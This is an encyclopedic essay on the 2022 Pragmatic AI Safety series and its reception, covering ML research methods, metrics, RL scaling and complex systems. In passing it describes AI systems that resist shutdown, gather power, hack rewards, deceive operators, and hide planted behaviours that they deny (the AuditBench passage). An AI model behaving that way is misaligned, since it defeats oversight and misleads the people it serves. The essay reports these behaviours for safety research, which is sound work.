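# The Pragmatic AI Safety Essays of 2022: Their Arguments and Their Reception

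## Who wrote the series, and what it proposed

Pragmatic AI Safety is a series of five essays on how to do artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks published it in May and June 2022 on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, three discussion sites that hosted much of the debate about the long-term dangers of AI. They wrote mainly for readers who already took those dangers seriously. They argued that some existing safety work could not take in many new researchers, and that other safety work made AI systems more capable. Their proposed approach, PAIS for short, copies the working methods of machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

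Alignment usually means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in a March 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could destroy humanity's entire future and potential. Permanently losing control to machines would count, even if people survived.

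Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, the last of the essays, used "alignment" more narrowly, to cover only the hazards that arise when a model pursues the wrong goals. They classed failures caused by attacks, or by situations unlike anything in the model's training, as robustness problems, and they wanted safety researchers to work on both alignment and robustness.

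### The field in early 2022

Alignment researchers in 2022 did very different things under one name. Some wrote papers on decision theory; others trained language models to summarise text.

The theoretical work came first. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, rigorous reasoning about the dangers of AI began in the 2000s, when researchers used decision theory to model an AI system as a rational agent. Such an agent assigns probabilities and values to the possible results of each action, then takes the action with the highest expected value. The researchers could then ask what such an agent would do in the real world if it were far more capable than people. For instance, it would have reason to gather power and resist being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. The best-known group doing this work was the Machine Intelligence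 Research Institute in Berkeley.

Woodside and Hendrycks called this theoretical work pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its practitioners had not settled which concrete questions to pursue. They also objected that it dealt only with risks from systems that did not yet exist. They thought it had made little progress and doubted that it could make much, since modern AI is hard to describe in the precise, universal mathematical terms that theorists want. They argued that such a field cannot grow quickly because it has few well-defined problems to give newcomers. A theorist could answer that the concepts have to come first and that adding people does not speed them up. In their introduction, Woodside and Hendrycks offered no measure of the theorists' progress, so their claim that it was small rests there on their own reading of the field.

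The newer work took place in deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI. Deep learning systems are neural networks with many layers. Developers train them by adjusting their numerical weights, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit the data. Woodside and Hendrycks described how quickly the field had changed. In 2012 developers trained AlexNet, then the leading network for recognising objects in photographs, on two graphics processors. Ten years later they used thousands, and their models answered bar exam questions and explained jokes. Safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind studied these systems directly, which Woodside and Hendrycks granted made the research more concrete and let experiments correct it faster.

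Woodside and Hendrycks were troubled that work on alignment could also make models more capable in general. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, as when a program learns a video game from the score. Nobody can write down a score for a good summary or a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most prominent alignment technique of the period, uses people's judgments instead. A model produces two summaries of the same text, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to predict what people will prefer. RL then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The trained model does more of what users want, which is alignment in the usual sense. But people also prefer smarter models, as Woodside and Hendrycks remarked, so training on such preferences tends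 to raise general ability too. They acknowledged that safety teams seemed to have had few other options.

They had one more complaint, against both groups: neither paid serious attention to the people, organisations, rules and incentives around an AI system.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had drawn a related distinction earlier that year in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of blog posts. He described two ways of thinking, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or will predictably get worse. Philosophers reason about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current system could act out, such as Nick Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips. Both groups worry about systems with the wrong objectives, but they disagree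 about cases such as a self-driving car that fails on an unfamiliar road. Engineers consider this a central safety problem, while Philosophers may expect more training data to fix it and worry about situations for which humans could not supply data even in principle.

Steinhardt started out mostly as an Engineer but came to be satisfied with neither side. He argued that machine learning systems have changed in kind as they grew, so some important failures may be absent from every existing system and may then appear too quickly for anyone to wait and study them. He also thought that Philosophers badly underrate experiments, because findings from current systems carry over to later ones surprisingly far.

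PAIS draws its concerns from Philosophy and its methods from Engineering, and Steinhardt's two conclusions have opposite implications for it. If experimental findings carry over well, measured progress on present-day models is a sound way to prepare for dangerous ones. But if the worst failures have no present-day counterpart, a programme built on measurement could improve steadily on every score it tracks and still miss them. Much of the later argument about the series concerns this tension.

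### The authors and the paper of 2021

Hendrycks introduced himself in the series in unusually personal terms. He came from what he called fundamentalist rural Missouri, and in high school he read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, a book about how much morality can demand of a person. At college he considered a career in proprietary trading so that he could give the earnings away. Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, advised him to go into AI and reduce existential risk directly. By his own account, he spent one week on general capabilities so that he would be free to choose his own topics, and then turned to safety. That week produced the GELU, a small mathematical function inside neural networks that many language models went on to use, although the series he co-wrote asked safety researchers to stay away from capabilities work.

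In May 2022 Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. He had chosen deep learning at a time when, as he recalled, most of the safety community studied reinforcement learning. Much of his published work consisted of benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a score that researchers use to compare methods. He had built them for corrupted images, ethical judgment and general knowledge. Woodside was a third-year undergraduate in computer science at Yale. He had done machine learning work at a start-up and at NASA, and came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. After an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he took leave from Yale to work with Hendrycks, and the series grew out of several months of conversation between them. A year later both worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit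 that Hendrycks directed, where they and a colleague wrote the survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). In the autumn of 2026 Hendrycks was still co-writing the center's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

Much of their research agenda had already appeared in a paper for academics, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI and Steinhardt, one of his two doctoral advisers. They grouped the problems under four aims:

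- Robustness: withstanding hazards such as rare events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring: detecting hazards, including abilities or hidden behaviours in a model that its developers did not know about.
- Alignment: reducing the hazards that come from the model's own objectives.
- External safety: protecting the setting in which people use the model, for example by making computers more secure or by improving the decisions of institutions in a crisis. Hendrycks (2023), in a summary also titled *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called this group "systemic safety", the name that stuck.

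The paper barely mentions existential risk. Hendrycks explained why in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (2021), an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest that alignment researchers read. He wrote that the list of problems was long enough to need thousands of people. He wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety, and the rest to treat AI at least as seriously as engineers treat the safety of nuclear power plants. But most academics, he wrote, would not touch research that concerned only artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the range of human abilities. He and his co-authors therefore left out the term "AGI" and hinted at extinction or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". He meant to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige rather than "alignment philosophy arguments".

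Another of Hendrycks's reasons for starting with familiar harms was that a community that will not act on risks it can already see is unlikely to act on unprecedented ones. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the alignment community, for its part, would have to give up its territorial habits and welcome very able researchers who do not post on internet forums or belong to the effective altruism movement.

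Recruiting people this way has an obvious drawback, because a researcher who comes for the prestige has no particular reason to pick, out of many robustness problems, the one that matters for human survival. Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to address this through their choice of problems. In an appendix they marked each of their twelve problems as bearing on both near-term and future risks, so that a researcher who cared only about near-term risks would still help with future ones. This helps less with the many choices a researcher makes while working on one of those problems, where the easiest paper to publish may not be the most useful one for preventing a catastrophe.

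The series partly completed this effort. Woodside and Hendrycks told their forum readers that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. They then revisited many of the same problems and gave the existential-risk reasons for working on each. For example, they presented anomaly detection, a statistical task in the academic version, as a way to catch an AI system that deceives its operators or a person using one to design a pathogen.

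### The three pillars

Woodside and Hendrycks rested PAIS on what they called three pillars.

They named the first "ML research precedents". Machine learning researchers have solved a widening range of technical problems, from protein folding to superhuman poker, through a system of conferences and citation counts that many of them regard as broken. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted safety research to adopt the habits behind that record. Researchers would break a distant goal into microcosms, which are smaller, tractable problems that keep its essential features. They would improve on one another's solutions, measure each contribution objectively and persuade anonymous reviewers of its worth. Woodside and Hendrycks argued that machine learning researchers are good at adding almost any feature to a system once they can measure it, and that many aspects of safety can be measured, so the same community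 could add those too. The second premise is the most important and the easiest to doubt, since a score for honesty or restraint may leave out what made the property worth having.

The second pillar is "minimal capabilities externalities". A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities, such as prediction, reasoning and planning, that safety research causes as a side effect. Woodside and Hendrycks asked safety researchers to keep these increases as small as possible, to show by measurement that they had done so, and to leave general progress to other machine learning researchers.

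The third, the "sociotechnical systems view", starts from the claim that technical work alone will not prevent a catastrophe. Whether a dangerous flaw does harm partly depends on incentives, regulation, protocols and above all safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organisation or field treats safety. Woodside and Hendrycks gave this as one reason to engage the whole machine learning community, and they mentioned Chinese researchers in particular.

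All three pillars support an argument about how many people should work on safety. Machine learning was advancing fast, so safety needed many more researchers. Theoretical work could not absorb them. The work at the companies could, but a large community doing safety research that also raised capabilities would speed up the advances it feared. Woodside and Hendrycks concluded that the field needed research that could grow large without doing harm, and they offered PAIS as a way to do it. A reader who thinks a few exceptional people will solve the problem has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

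The argument also explains why they called PAIS complementary. They presented it as a "simple, underrated, and complementary research paradigm" on the page that collects the essays, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, and wrote in the introduction that it should stand alongside current approaches, not replace them. Their case concerns what the next thousand researchers should do and doesn't require established theorists to stop their work. In practice, though, the approaches compete for the same students and grants, and the essays give newcomers reasons to prefer PAIS.

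### The essays and their dates

The five essays appeared within about a month.

- *Introduction to Pragmatic AI Safety* (9 May 2022) contains the criticism of existing work and the three pillars.
- *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field [Pragmatic AI Safety #2]* (9 May 2022) describes how machine learning makes progress, chiefly through well-defined goals and metrics.
- *Complex Systems for AI Safety* (between 9 May and 10 June 2022) applies the study of complex systems, whose collective behaviour nobody can read off from the parts taken singly, and argues for pursuing several research directions at once.
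- *Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities* (also between those dates) deals with how research comes to have a very large impact and sets out the rule behind the second pillar.
- *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (10 June 2022) rates a list of research areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and gives the objections to each.

Woodside and Hendrycks announced a sixth essay, with advice on conducting good research and navigating the field. It seems never to have appeared, since the *Pragmatic AI Safety* page still listed only five essays in April 2025. They had originally planned five, and the number rose to six when they split the third in two. The missing essay matters somewhat because Woodside and Hendrycks hoped the series would bring in large numbers of new researchers, and this essay was to be their practical guide.

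Hendrycks and Mazeika did publish a supplement, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), an academic paper addressed to AI researchers. They posted it on 13 June, three days after the fifth essay, and had revised it six times by late September. Hendrycks put existential risk in the title, although less than a year earlier he had avoided raising it openly for fear of losing that audience.

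## Why the series took machine learning research as its model

Woodside and Hendrycks made their case for the first pillar mainly in the second essay, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*. They wrote it for people who worried about AI but had never worked in machine learning, and much of it describes where researchers publish, who pays them, and how little supervision doctoral students get. Through this description, the essay argues that researchers can make progress by defining a problem, choosing a way to score results, and getting many strangers to compete on a small version of it.

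### Problems, scores and wind tunnels

Woodside and Hendrycks illustrated the first step with cultural history. Jewish folklore had golems, clay figures brought to life that sometimes did evil. Stories such as *Terminator* made the hostile machine more concrete. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about AI as a possible existential risk, and others have since tried to define solvable technical problems. In Woodside and Hendrycks's account, artists and philosophers supply the questions and scientists work towards the answers. They therefore saw conceptual work as useful, but gave it a role that more or less ends once somebody has stated the problem.

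The next step is to define a metric, which reduces the problem to something manageable. Researchers can then compare very different methods on the same scale and detect gains too small to notice by eye, which matters because most gains are small. Woodside and Hendrycks distrusted metrics that depend heavily on human judges. Judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and universities often require ethics approval to use them. Woodside and Hendrycks concluded that anyone starting on a new machine learning problem should first define a good metric.

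That preference is awkward for safety, because RLHF runs on the judgments of people.

Woodside and Hendrycks also knew how researchers abuse metrics. Some set a record for accuracy on unfamiliar data while making their model's confidence estimates less reliable. Others report results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and leave out the harder CIFAR-100 because their method does badly there. Reviewers often miss both tricks. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that the best papers improve one measure without harming the others, or give up very little for a large gain. Reviewers can use this standard to find hidden harm only in properties that someone has measured.

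The essays also discuss microcosms, which are small versions of a problem. In their example, a designer who wants a racing bicycle to be aerodynamic starts in a wind tunnel, which is simpler than a road but similar enough for the designer to learn from. Other simplifications leave out too much. The essays say this of some gridworlds, which are toy environments in which an agent moves between squares.

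Woodside and Hendrycks used ImageNet as their example of a good microcosm. It is a large set of labeled photographs, and the task is to name what each one shows. Researchers use it because a network that does well on it usually also does well at other visual tasks, such as detecting or outlining objects; few care about the labeling itself. The components they invent for it are useful even beyond vision. Residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a network's layers, came out of image classification and then helped with text and speech. Woodside and Hendrycks attribute this partly to statistical properties that different kinds of natural data share. Progress on ImageNet also depended more on good ideas than on computing power, so academics could compete.

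Researchers learned that ImageNet was a good microcosm by checking whether better scores on it went with better results on other visual tasks. They could do this because those tasks already existed. Nobody can run the same check for a catastrophe caused by a system that does not exist yet. The nearest substitute is to see whether scores on one generation of models predict the behaviour of the next.

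The essay's charts of past progress raise a different doubt, which is whether a metric makes progress likely as well as visible, as Woodside and Hendrycks sometimes implied. Improvement was roughly steady on heavily studied measures, but progress on adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, had been "fairly slow". This was a safety problem with a clear score, and machine learning researchers considered it respectable, yet the recipe had not done much for it. Object detection also barely improved between 2017 and 2021, despite good metrics and strong commercial backing.

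### Who makes the progress, and who judges it

Pragmatic AI Safety calls for many researchers, but its citation figures suggest that a small share of them produce most of the influential work. The series counted citations at 12 leading conferences, because machine learning researchers publish their important papers at conferences and seldom in journals. The data came from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and the series warned that it was approximate.

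| Group | Share of the group's citations |
|---|---|
| Top 1% of 5,155 papers from 2016 | 52.7% |
| Top 0.1% of those papers | 30.4% |
| Bottom half of those papers | 2.8% |
| Top 1% of 26,381 researchers, 2016–2020 | 35.5% |
| Top 0.1% of those researchers | 13.6% |

The rows for researchers count only papers on which the person was first author. One paper, which introduced a training method called Adam, received 11.6% of all citations to the 2016 papers. Adam's inventors presented it at a conference in 2015, so the data contain at least one dating error. Without that paper, the top 1% would still have nearly half of the citations.

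Woodside and Hendrycks asked whether this was luck. They took researchers whose first lead-author paper at one of these conferences appeared in 2015, and compared citations to their papers from 2016 and 2017 with citations to their papers from 2018 to 2020. On a logarithmic scale the correlation was 0.55. The square of that is about 0.3, so a researcher's earlier record accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the later one, which is more than luck alone would produce. Talent may not be the only other cause, because early success also brings a better post, better students and more readers. Woodside and Hendrycks called this the Matthew effect, after the biblical verse in which those who have receive more. They warned readers to correct for it when judging a researcher's ability, though their correlation is not adjusted for it.

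Citations show which papers other researchers used, or at least thought they had to mention, so they are some evidence of who influences the field. Woodside and Hendrycks were explicit that influence and value can differ, and for safety the difference can be large. Adam, a general-purpose tool for training almost any network, tops the list because people building more capable systems needed it. A paper that persuaded developers to abandon a dangerous method might collect far fewer citations. The people at the top of these lists are worth studying for anyone who wants to learn how to move the machine learning field, but the lists don't show whether those people would be good at preventing a disaster.

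The skew is also in tension with the series' wider argument that safety needed thousands more people. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that most researchers have essentially no impact, and that people who excel in one area often do poorly in another, as when the basketball player Michael Jordan failed to become a leading baseball player. If so, recruiting a thousand researchers adds only a handful of useful ones, and hiring a star from another subfield may add none. They could answer that nobody can identify the handful in advance, and that their kind of safety work requires the same experimental skills as ordinary deep learning. If the second answer is right, PAIS is easier to staff than theoretical alignment would be, but it also depends on those skills being suited to the useful safety problems.

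Conference reviewers do not reliably pick out the important work either. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%. Random decisions would have produced 77.5% and perfect agreement zero, so the result was closer to chance than to perfect agreement. At another conference, ICLR 2020, reviewers' scores were only very weakly related to later citations after analysts controlled for which papers were accepted.

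Woodside and Hendrycks still defended peer review. They argued that young researchers need blunt comments from people who owe them nothing, and that most people write better papers when they expect hostile readers. They compared review to democracy, flawed but better than the alternatives, such as "trial by upvote", apparently a reference to voting on LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly complains that researchers who worry about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

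Since reviewers are unreliable, Woodside and Hendrycks wanted to leave the final judgment of research to "the test of time". This is reasonable for work on image classifiers, but the systems that safety research concerns may be built before anyone can tell which of that research was good.

### The dispute over theory

Woodside and Hendrycks used the history of computer vision to warn against relying on theory. In the 1980s, many researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on it with geometry, probabilistic models and control theory. They had largely completed the geometric analysis by the 1990s, but computers still could not recognise much. Large gains came in the 2000s, and then deep learning took over with the help of huge image collections and far more computing power. Woodside and Hendrycks concluded that researchers cannot simply choose their favourite paradigm, because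 which one works depends on the problem. They wrote that someone who starts building a mail-delivery robot by studying differential geometry is doing it wrong.

The Pragmatic AI Safety essays classed deep learning as mostly engineering science, along with the steam engine and the sailing boat, where people tinker until something works and the explanation often comes later. Deep learning methods were hard to explain even in hindsight, and researchers were still arguing about why residual connections work. The third essay extended this view into a claim about what kind of thing an AI system is.

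The history supports a narrower lesson than the one the essays draw. Training a neural network is itself a form of optimisation, one of the mathematical tools they list for the 1980s. Computer vision researchers failed when they tried to work out a solution by hand before letting a machine learn one from data.

Morgan Rogers, a commenter on LessWrong, objected to most of this. Rogers thought it ironic that a series about practical safety spent its longest post on how AI became more capable. Rogers wrote that the account of metrics was true but irrelevant, unless Woodside and Hendrycks meant to reduce AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behaviour. Rogers also argued that safety needs theory for questions like the puzzle about residual connections, because people have to understand what happens inside a system well enough to notice risks that no benchmark covers.

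Woodside replied, adding that Hendrycks had not reviewed his answer. He wrote that the post was about how to find things out and that safety techniques would come later in the series. He argued that anyone who wants to shape machine learning systems should care which approaches have shaped them before, and that mathematical proofs mostly had not. He conceded that a usable theory would give much firmer assurance than trial and error. He also conceded that anyone who thinks trial and error can never make AI safe should work on theory, whatever its record, though he did not think so himself.

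Rogers replied that theory had guided machine learning for decades and lost its place only because learned systems performed better. Rogers concluded that a theoretically sound system might be less capable, but that safety might justify the loss. Rogers also rejected the claim that theory had produced nothing usable, because theorists had identified failures that later appeared in real systems, and people regularly worked out attacks on image classifiers in theory first. Finally, Rogers argued that many people were already iterating and that theory would benefit from some of their experience.

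The criticism that the series reduces safety to metrics fits the second essay but not the whole series, which has two other pillars. The best point in the exchange is that some risks fall outside the benchmarks, and Woodside did not really answer it. The papers that trade one measure against another show how easily a score can miss damage.

Woodside's inference from capabilities to safety is reasonable up to a point. If mathematicians struggle to prove things about deep networks, they will struggle whether the proofs concern capabilities or safety. Proofs are still limited. According to *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), existing guarantees for a widely used training algorithm hold only under structural assumptions, and they don't extend to AI agents that handle images, use tools and learn from several rewards at once. But capabilities researchers have never much needed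 proofs, because they can publish and sell a method that works on most inputs. Someone guarding against one rare disaster may need more than that. Theory may therefore be scarce partly because there has been little demand for it.

Rogers was right that developers can trade capability for soundness, but it is hard to see who would. A developer who accepts a weaker system loses customers to one who does not, unless a rule binds them both, and Rogers proposed no such rule in the comment.

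Whether theory predicted real failures depends on what counts as theory. People argued long before today's language models that a system trained on a reward might find ways to collect it without doing the intended task. Models now do this when they write code, and *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) describes it as a current problem. This supports Rogers but doesn't refute Woodside, who had limited his claim to mathematical proofs. The image classifiers are a weaker example, because Christian Szegedy and his colleagues discovered through experiments on trained networks in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier name the wrong object. The theoretical explanations came afterwards, though some of them helped people build faster attacks. Conceptual argument has a decent record of identifying what might go wrong and a much poorer record of finding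 fixes, and the story about golems and Bostrom already gave it the role of identifying possible failures.

In a post arguing for a particular metric, Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, complained that people who design network architectures know what they are trying to do and can tell when it works, whereas alignment researchers usually can't. He said that as a result, newcomers don't know what to work on and the field defers to a few leading thinkers. Woodside and Hendrycks had said much the same three years earlier.

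His candidate came from alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals or unwanted behaviors in a model. Researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, then have a second AI system, the auditing agent, look for it using the tools they provide. They repeat this many times, and a new tool counts as progress if the agent finds the flaw more often with it.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed. He argued that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones, and that nobody could have listed in advance the problems Darwin's theory would solve. He also held that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and that junior researchers ought to feel unsure in a field this confusing. Marks agreed about bad metrics but answered that a real insight should let its owner do something nobody else can, as physicists had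 shown in 1945 with the atomic bomb. He asked Ngo to say what was wrong with this metric in particular. Ngo objected to metrics in general, so his argument does little to settle whether this one is any good.

A comment by Fabien Roger challenged the PAIS model of progress more seriously, although he seemed friendlier to the proposal. He wrote that people in capabilities research stack up tricks that are each worth a couple of percentage points, but he expected an auditing method to find a given planted flaw either almost always or almost never. If he is right, the slow accumulation that Woodside and Hendrycks admired is less useful for auditing, at least for now, and the hard part is building good test models. Marks estimated that the first one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

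Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, soon built such a test. *AuditBench* (2026) released 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country, which the models do not admit to when asked. This shows that researchers can turn at least one alignment problem into a shared test, and that Rogers dismissed the idea too quickly. It is less clear that the test is a good microcosm, because all of its flaws were planted. Marks had warned that researchers who practise only on planted flaws may develop methods that work on nothing else. He suggested also using flaws that users had found in released models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw one version of GPT-4o.

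### Creative destruction and the forecast about reinforcement learning

Woodside and Hendrycks had another reason to value datasets and communities over particular methods. Machine learning goes through what they called creative destruction, in which a new technique arrives like a "tsunami" and makes the old ones worthless. Almost no work in language processing from before BERT, a Google model of 2018, still mattered in 2022, and the same was true of computer vision before AlexNet. The new methods tend to perform much better, need less effort and work more or less out of the box.

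Woodside and Hendrycks asked the reader to imagine someone in the late 2000s who cared about AI safety. That person could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful in 2022. But they could have built a dataset, or drawn more people into the subject, some of whom would have become professors with their own students by 2022. Woodside and Hendrycks argued that safety researchers should invest in datasets, research communities and safety culture because these things last.

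Their evidence that datasets outlast methods is good. In object detection, deep learning completely replaced the earlier methods, but scores kept improving at the same rate, so the measure outlasted the methods people had used to improve it. The evidence that trained people remain useful is mixed. The same essay describes how experts in older techniques lost their standing when deep learning arrived, because careful mathematical work had not prepared them for tinkering. They could still teach and recruit, but much of their expertise became obsolete along with their methods. Safety tests may also age faster than ImageNet did. Marks expected auditing tests to need rebuilding as models and training methods change, because how hard a hidden flaw is to find depends on the model.

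Woodside and Hendrycks then wrote that, "by some indications," large models would soon transform reinforcement learning (RL) as they had already transformed language and vision. They described RL as extremely unwieldy and in need of careful tuning to achieve anything. It also often relied on simplifying assumptions that other fields had already abandoned, such as that an agent needs to know only the present state of its world. If the forecast came true, the methods of RL safety researchers might become obsolete too. The two advised people to develop safety proposals for deep learning instead, which they considered the safer choice in both the short and the long term.

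Large models did transform reinforcement learning (RL). Developers now train a language model on text before applying RL, so the system already knows a great deal when the rewards begin. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes RL as having become "central to training" such models. It reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) on RL for its R1-Zero model, equal to 3.75% of the computation in the earlier training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for its o3 model as for o1.

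*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the amount of text a model was first trained on largely determines how fast RL improves it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, on mathematical problems, larger models learned more from the same amount of computation.

Woodside and Hendrycks had included this possibility in their list of routes to more capable AI, as a view popular at Meta and Google Brain. Its supporters thought RL wasted data because agents started without prior knowledge, and that learning from unlabelled data first would fix this. Woodside and Hendrycks also reported a hope that AI systems could improve themselves through mathematics and programming, since a computer can check the answers. This is close to what happened. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program tests the model's code or checks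 its solution and gives the reward, without human ratings.

Some of the old algorithms survived the upheaval. The standard method for training language models on human preferences became proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which John Schulman, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had published with colleagues in 2017. PPO makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned more reward than expected, and it limits how far any single update can move the model. A popular successor, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the expected reward, and *Relax* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a separate network to estimate it. Methods in the style of DQN, which DeepMind made famous by teaching a program to play Atari games, lost out, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But a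 researcher who understood PPO in 2017 would still recognise much of what the leading companies do.

RL is also still hard to use. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instability and high computing costs among the faults of PPO-based methods, and researchers still publish on how to choose the settings, as in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Khatri and colleagues called the craft "more art than science". In one of their experiments, doing the arithmetic in a network's last layer more precisely raised the highest success rate the model could reach from 0.52 to 0.61. Hardly anyone would have predicted that from theory alone, so it supports what Woodside and Hendrycks wrote about tinkering. It also shows that nothing yet works without adjustment.

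Khatri and colleagues tried to make the results more predictable. They fitted the growth of a model's success rate R with the computation C spent on RL to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that some training recipes look better in small experiments but fall behind in large ones, so they compared the fitted curves instead of the early scores. This is about as good as a microcosm can be, and it works because someone could afford to finish the long run and check the prediction.

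The prediction about RL safety methods partly came true. RLHF was a safety method from RL, and it became a standard part of training. In mathematics and coding, though, a checking program has replaced RLHF's model of human preferences. Another device, the KL penalty, keeps a model close to its behaviour before RL began. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as a guard against reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward by some trick. Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out of their basic recipe, in line with published reports of large training runs.

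The advice held up less well than the forecast because it treated deep learning and RL as separate fields that a researcher could choose between. By 2025 the most important systems combined the two. Someone who followed the advice in 2022 and turned to language models would have studied the right systems. But if they also stopped reading about how agents respond to a badly chosen reward, they would have had to catch up when language models began to behave the same way. The argument about tsunamis concerned methods, but Woodside and Hendrycks applied it to a whole field, including problems that were likely to outlast the field's algorithms.

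The same change made their model of progress harder to copy. They had observed that academics prefer subjects where a good idea can matter more than a large budget. According to Khatri and colleagues, progress in RL for language models now depends on large experiments that exclude most academics. The Chinese company Xiaomi, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), reported spending $2.6 million on the RL stage of a single model. Many researchers can still compete on a shared test such as *AuditBench*, but few can afford to repeat the training that produces the behaviour they most need to understand.

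## What the series took from complex systems theory

In their second essay, Woodside and Hendrycks described how deep learning advances by tinkering. In the third, *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, they gave a reason to expect this. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, which people cannot understand by taking them apart. They thought the same was true of the companies that build AI and of the research community, and most of the essay is about how to steer that community. The essay discusses neural networks only briefly, but Hendrycks later built a good deal on that discussion.

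### What makes a system complex

The series defines a complex system as one that has many interacting components and shows emergent collective behaviour, meaning that the whole does things no component does alone. Examples include financial markets, power grids, insect colonies, the weather, cells and brains.

Woodside and Hendrycks thought that scientists' two standard ways of simplifying a large system work poorly for complex systems. The first is to study each part separately, as a watchmaker can with the wheels of a watch. The parts of a complex system depend on one another so heavily that a part behaves differently once someone isolates it. The second is to use averages, as physicists can with a gas because its molecules move almost independently. Much of statistics relies on this kind of independence, and a complex system is too organised to provide it.

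They wrote that studying the components in pairs isn't enough either, and gave an example from language processing. A "bag of n-grams" represents a text by counting short runs of words and ignoring where they occur. It works far worse than attention, the mechanism that lets a modern language model relate each word to the others around it. The example shows that context matters, but it fits their point awkwardly because attention also scores words largely in pairs. The richer interactions come from stacking many layers of attention.

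They gave four reasons for counting neural networks as complex systems:

- Distributed functions: a network spreads fragments of a concept over many units, with a lot of duplication.
- Many weak, nonlinear connections: most of the weights are not zero, and a unit's output is not simply proportional to its input.
- Self-organisation: developers choose a measure of error, and the training process fills in the network's internal content.
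- Adaptivity: some models pick up a new task from a few examples, and others go on learning while people use them.

These descriptions are fair, and they are good reasons to expect analysis by parts to be difficult, but they don't show that it must fail. A heart also organises itself as an embryo grows, and its parts constantly affect one another, yet physiologists explain it rather well in terms of chambers and valves.

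Woodside and Hendrycks used the broad category of complex systems because lessons that hold across many dangerous systems are less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. People often ask whether making AI safe is like making a rocket or a power plant safe, and every such comparison is wrong in some respect. Safety engineers had already used a complex systems approach to analyse accidents, looking for many contributing factors where they had once looked for a root cause. The drawback is that anything true of ant colonies, stock markets and language models may be too general for an engineer to act on.

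### John Gall's maxims

Most of the essay's lessons about AI come from *The Systems Bible*, a half-joking book by the American paediatrician John Gall about why organisations and other systems fail. Woodside and Hendrycks called Gall's maxims "highly simplified", explained each one and gave its implication for AI. They dated the book to 1975, when the first edition appeared. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) listed the 2002 edition.

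One of Gall's maxims is that systems develop their own goals as soon as they exist. Whatever task its founders gave it, a system's working goals come partly from how it is organised. A charity set up to fight a disease, for example, hires staff who have reasons to keep it open after the disease has gone. Woodside and Hendrycks pointed to self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that AI systems could develop in this way.

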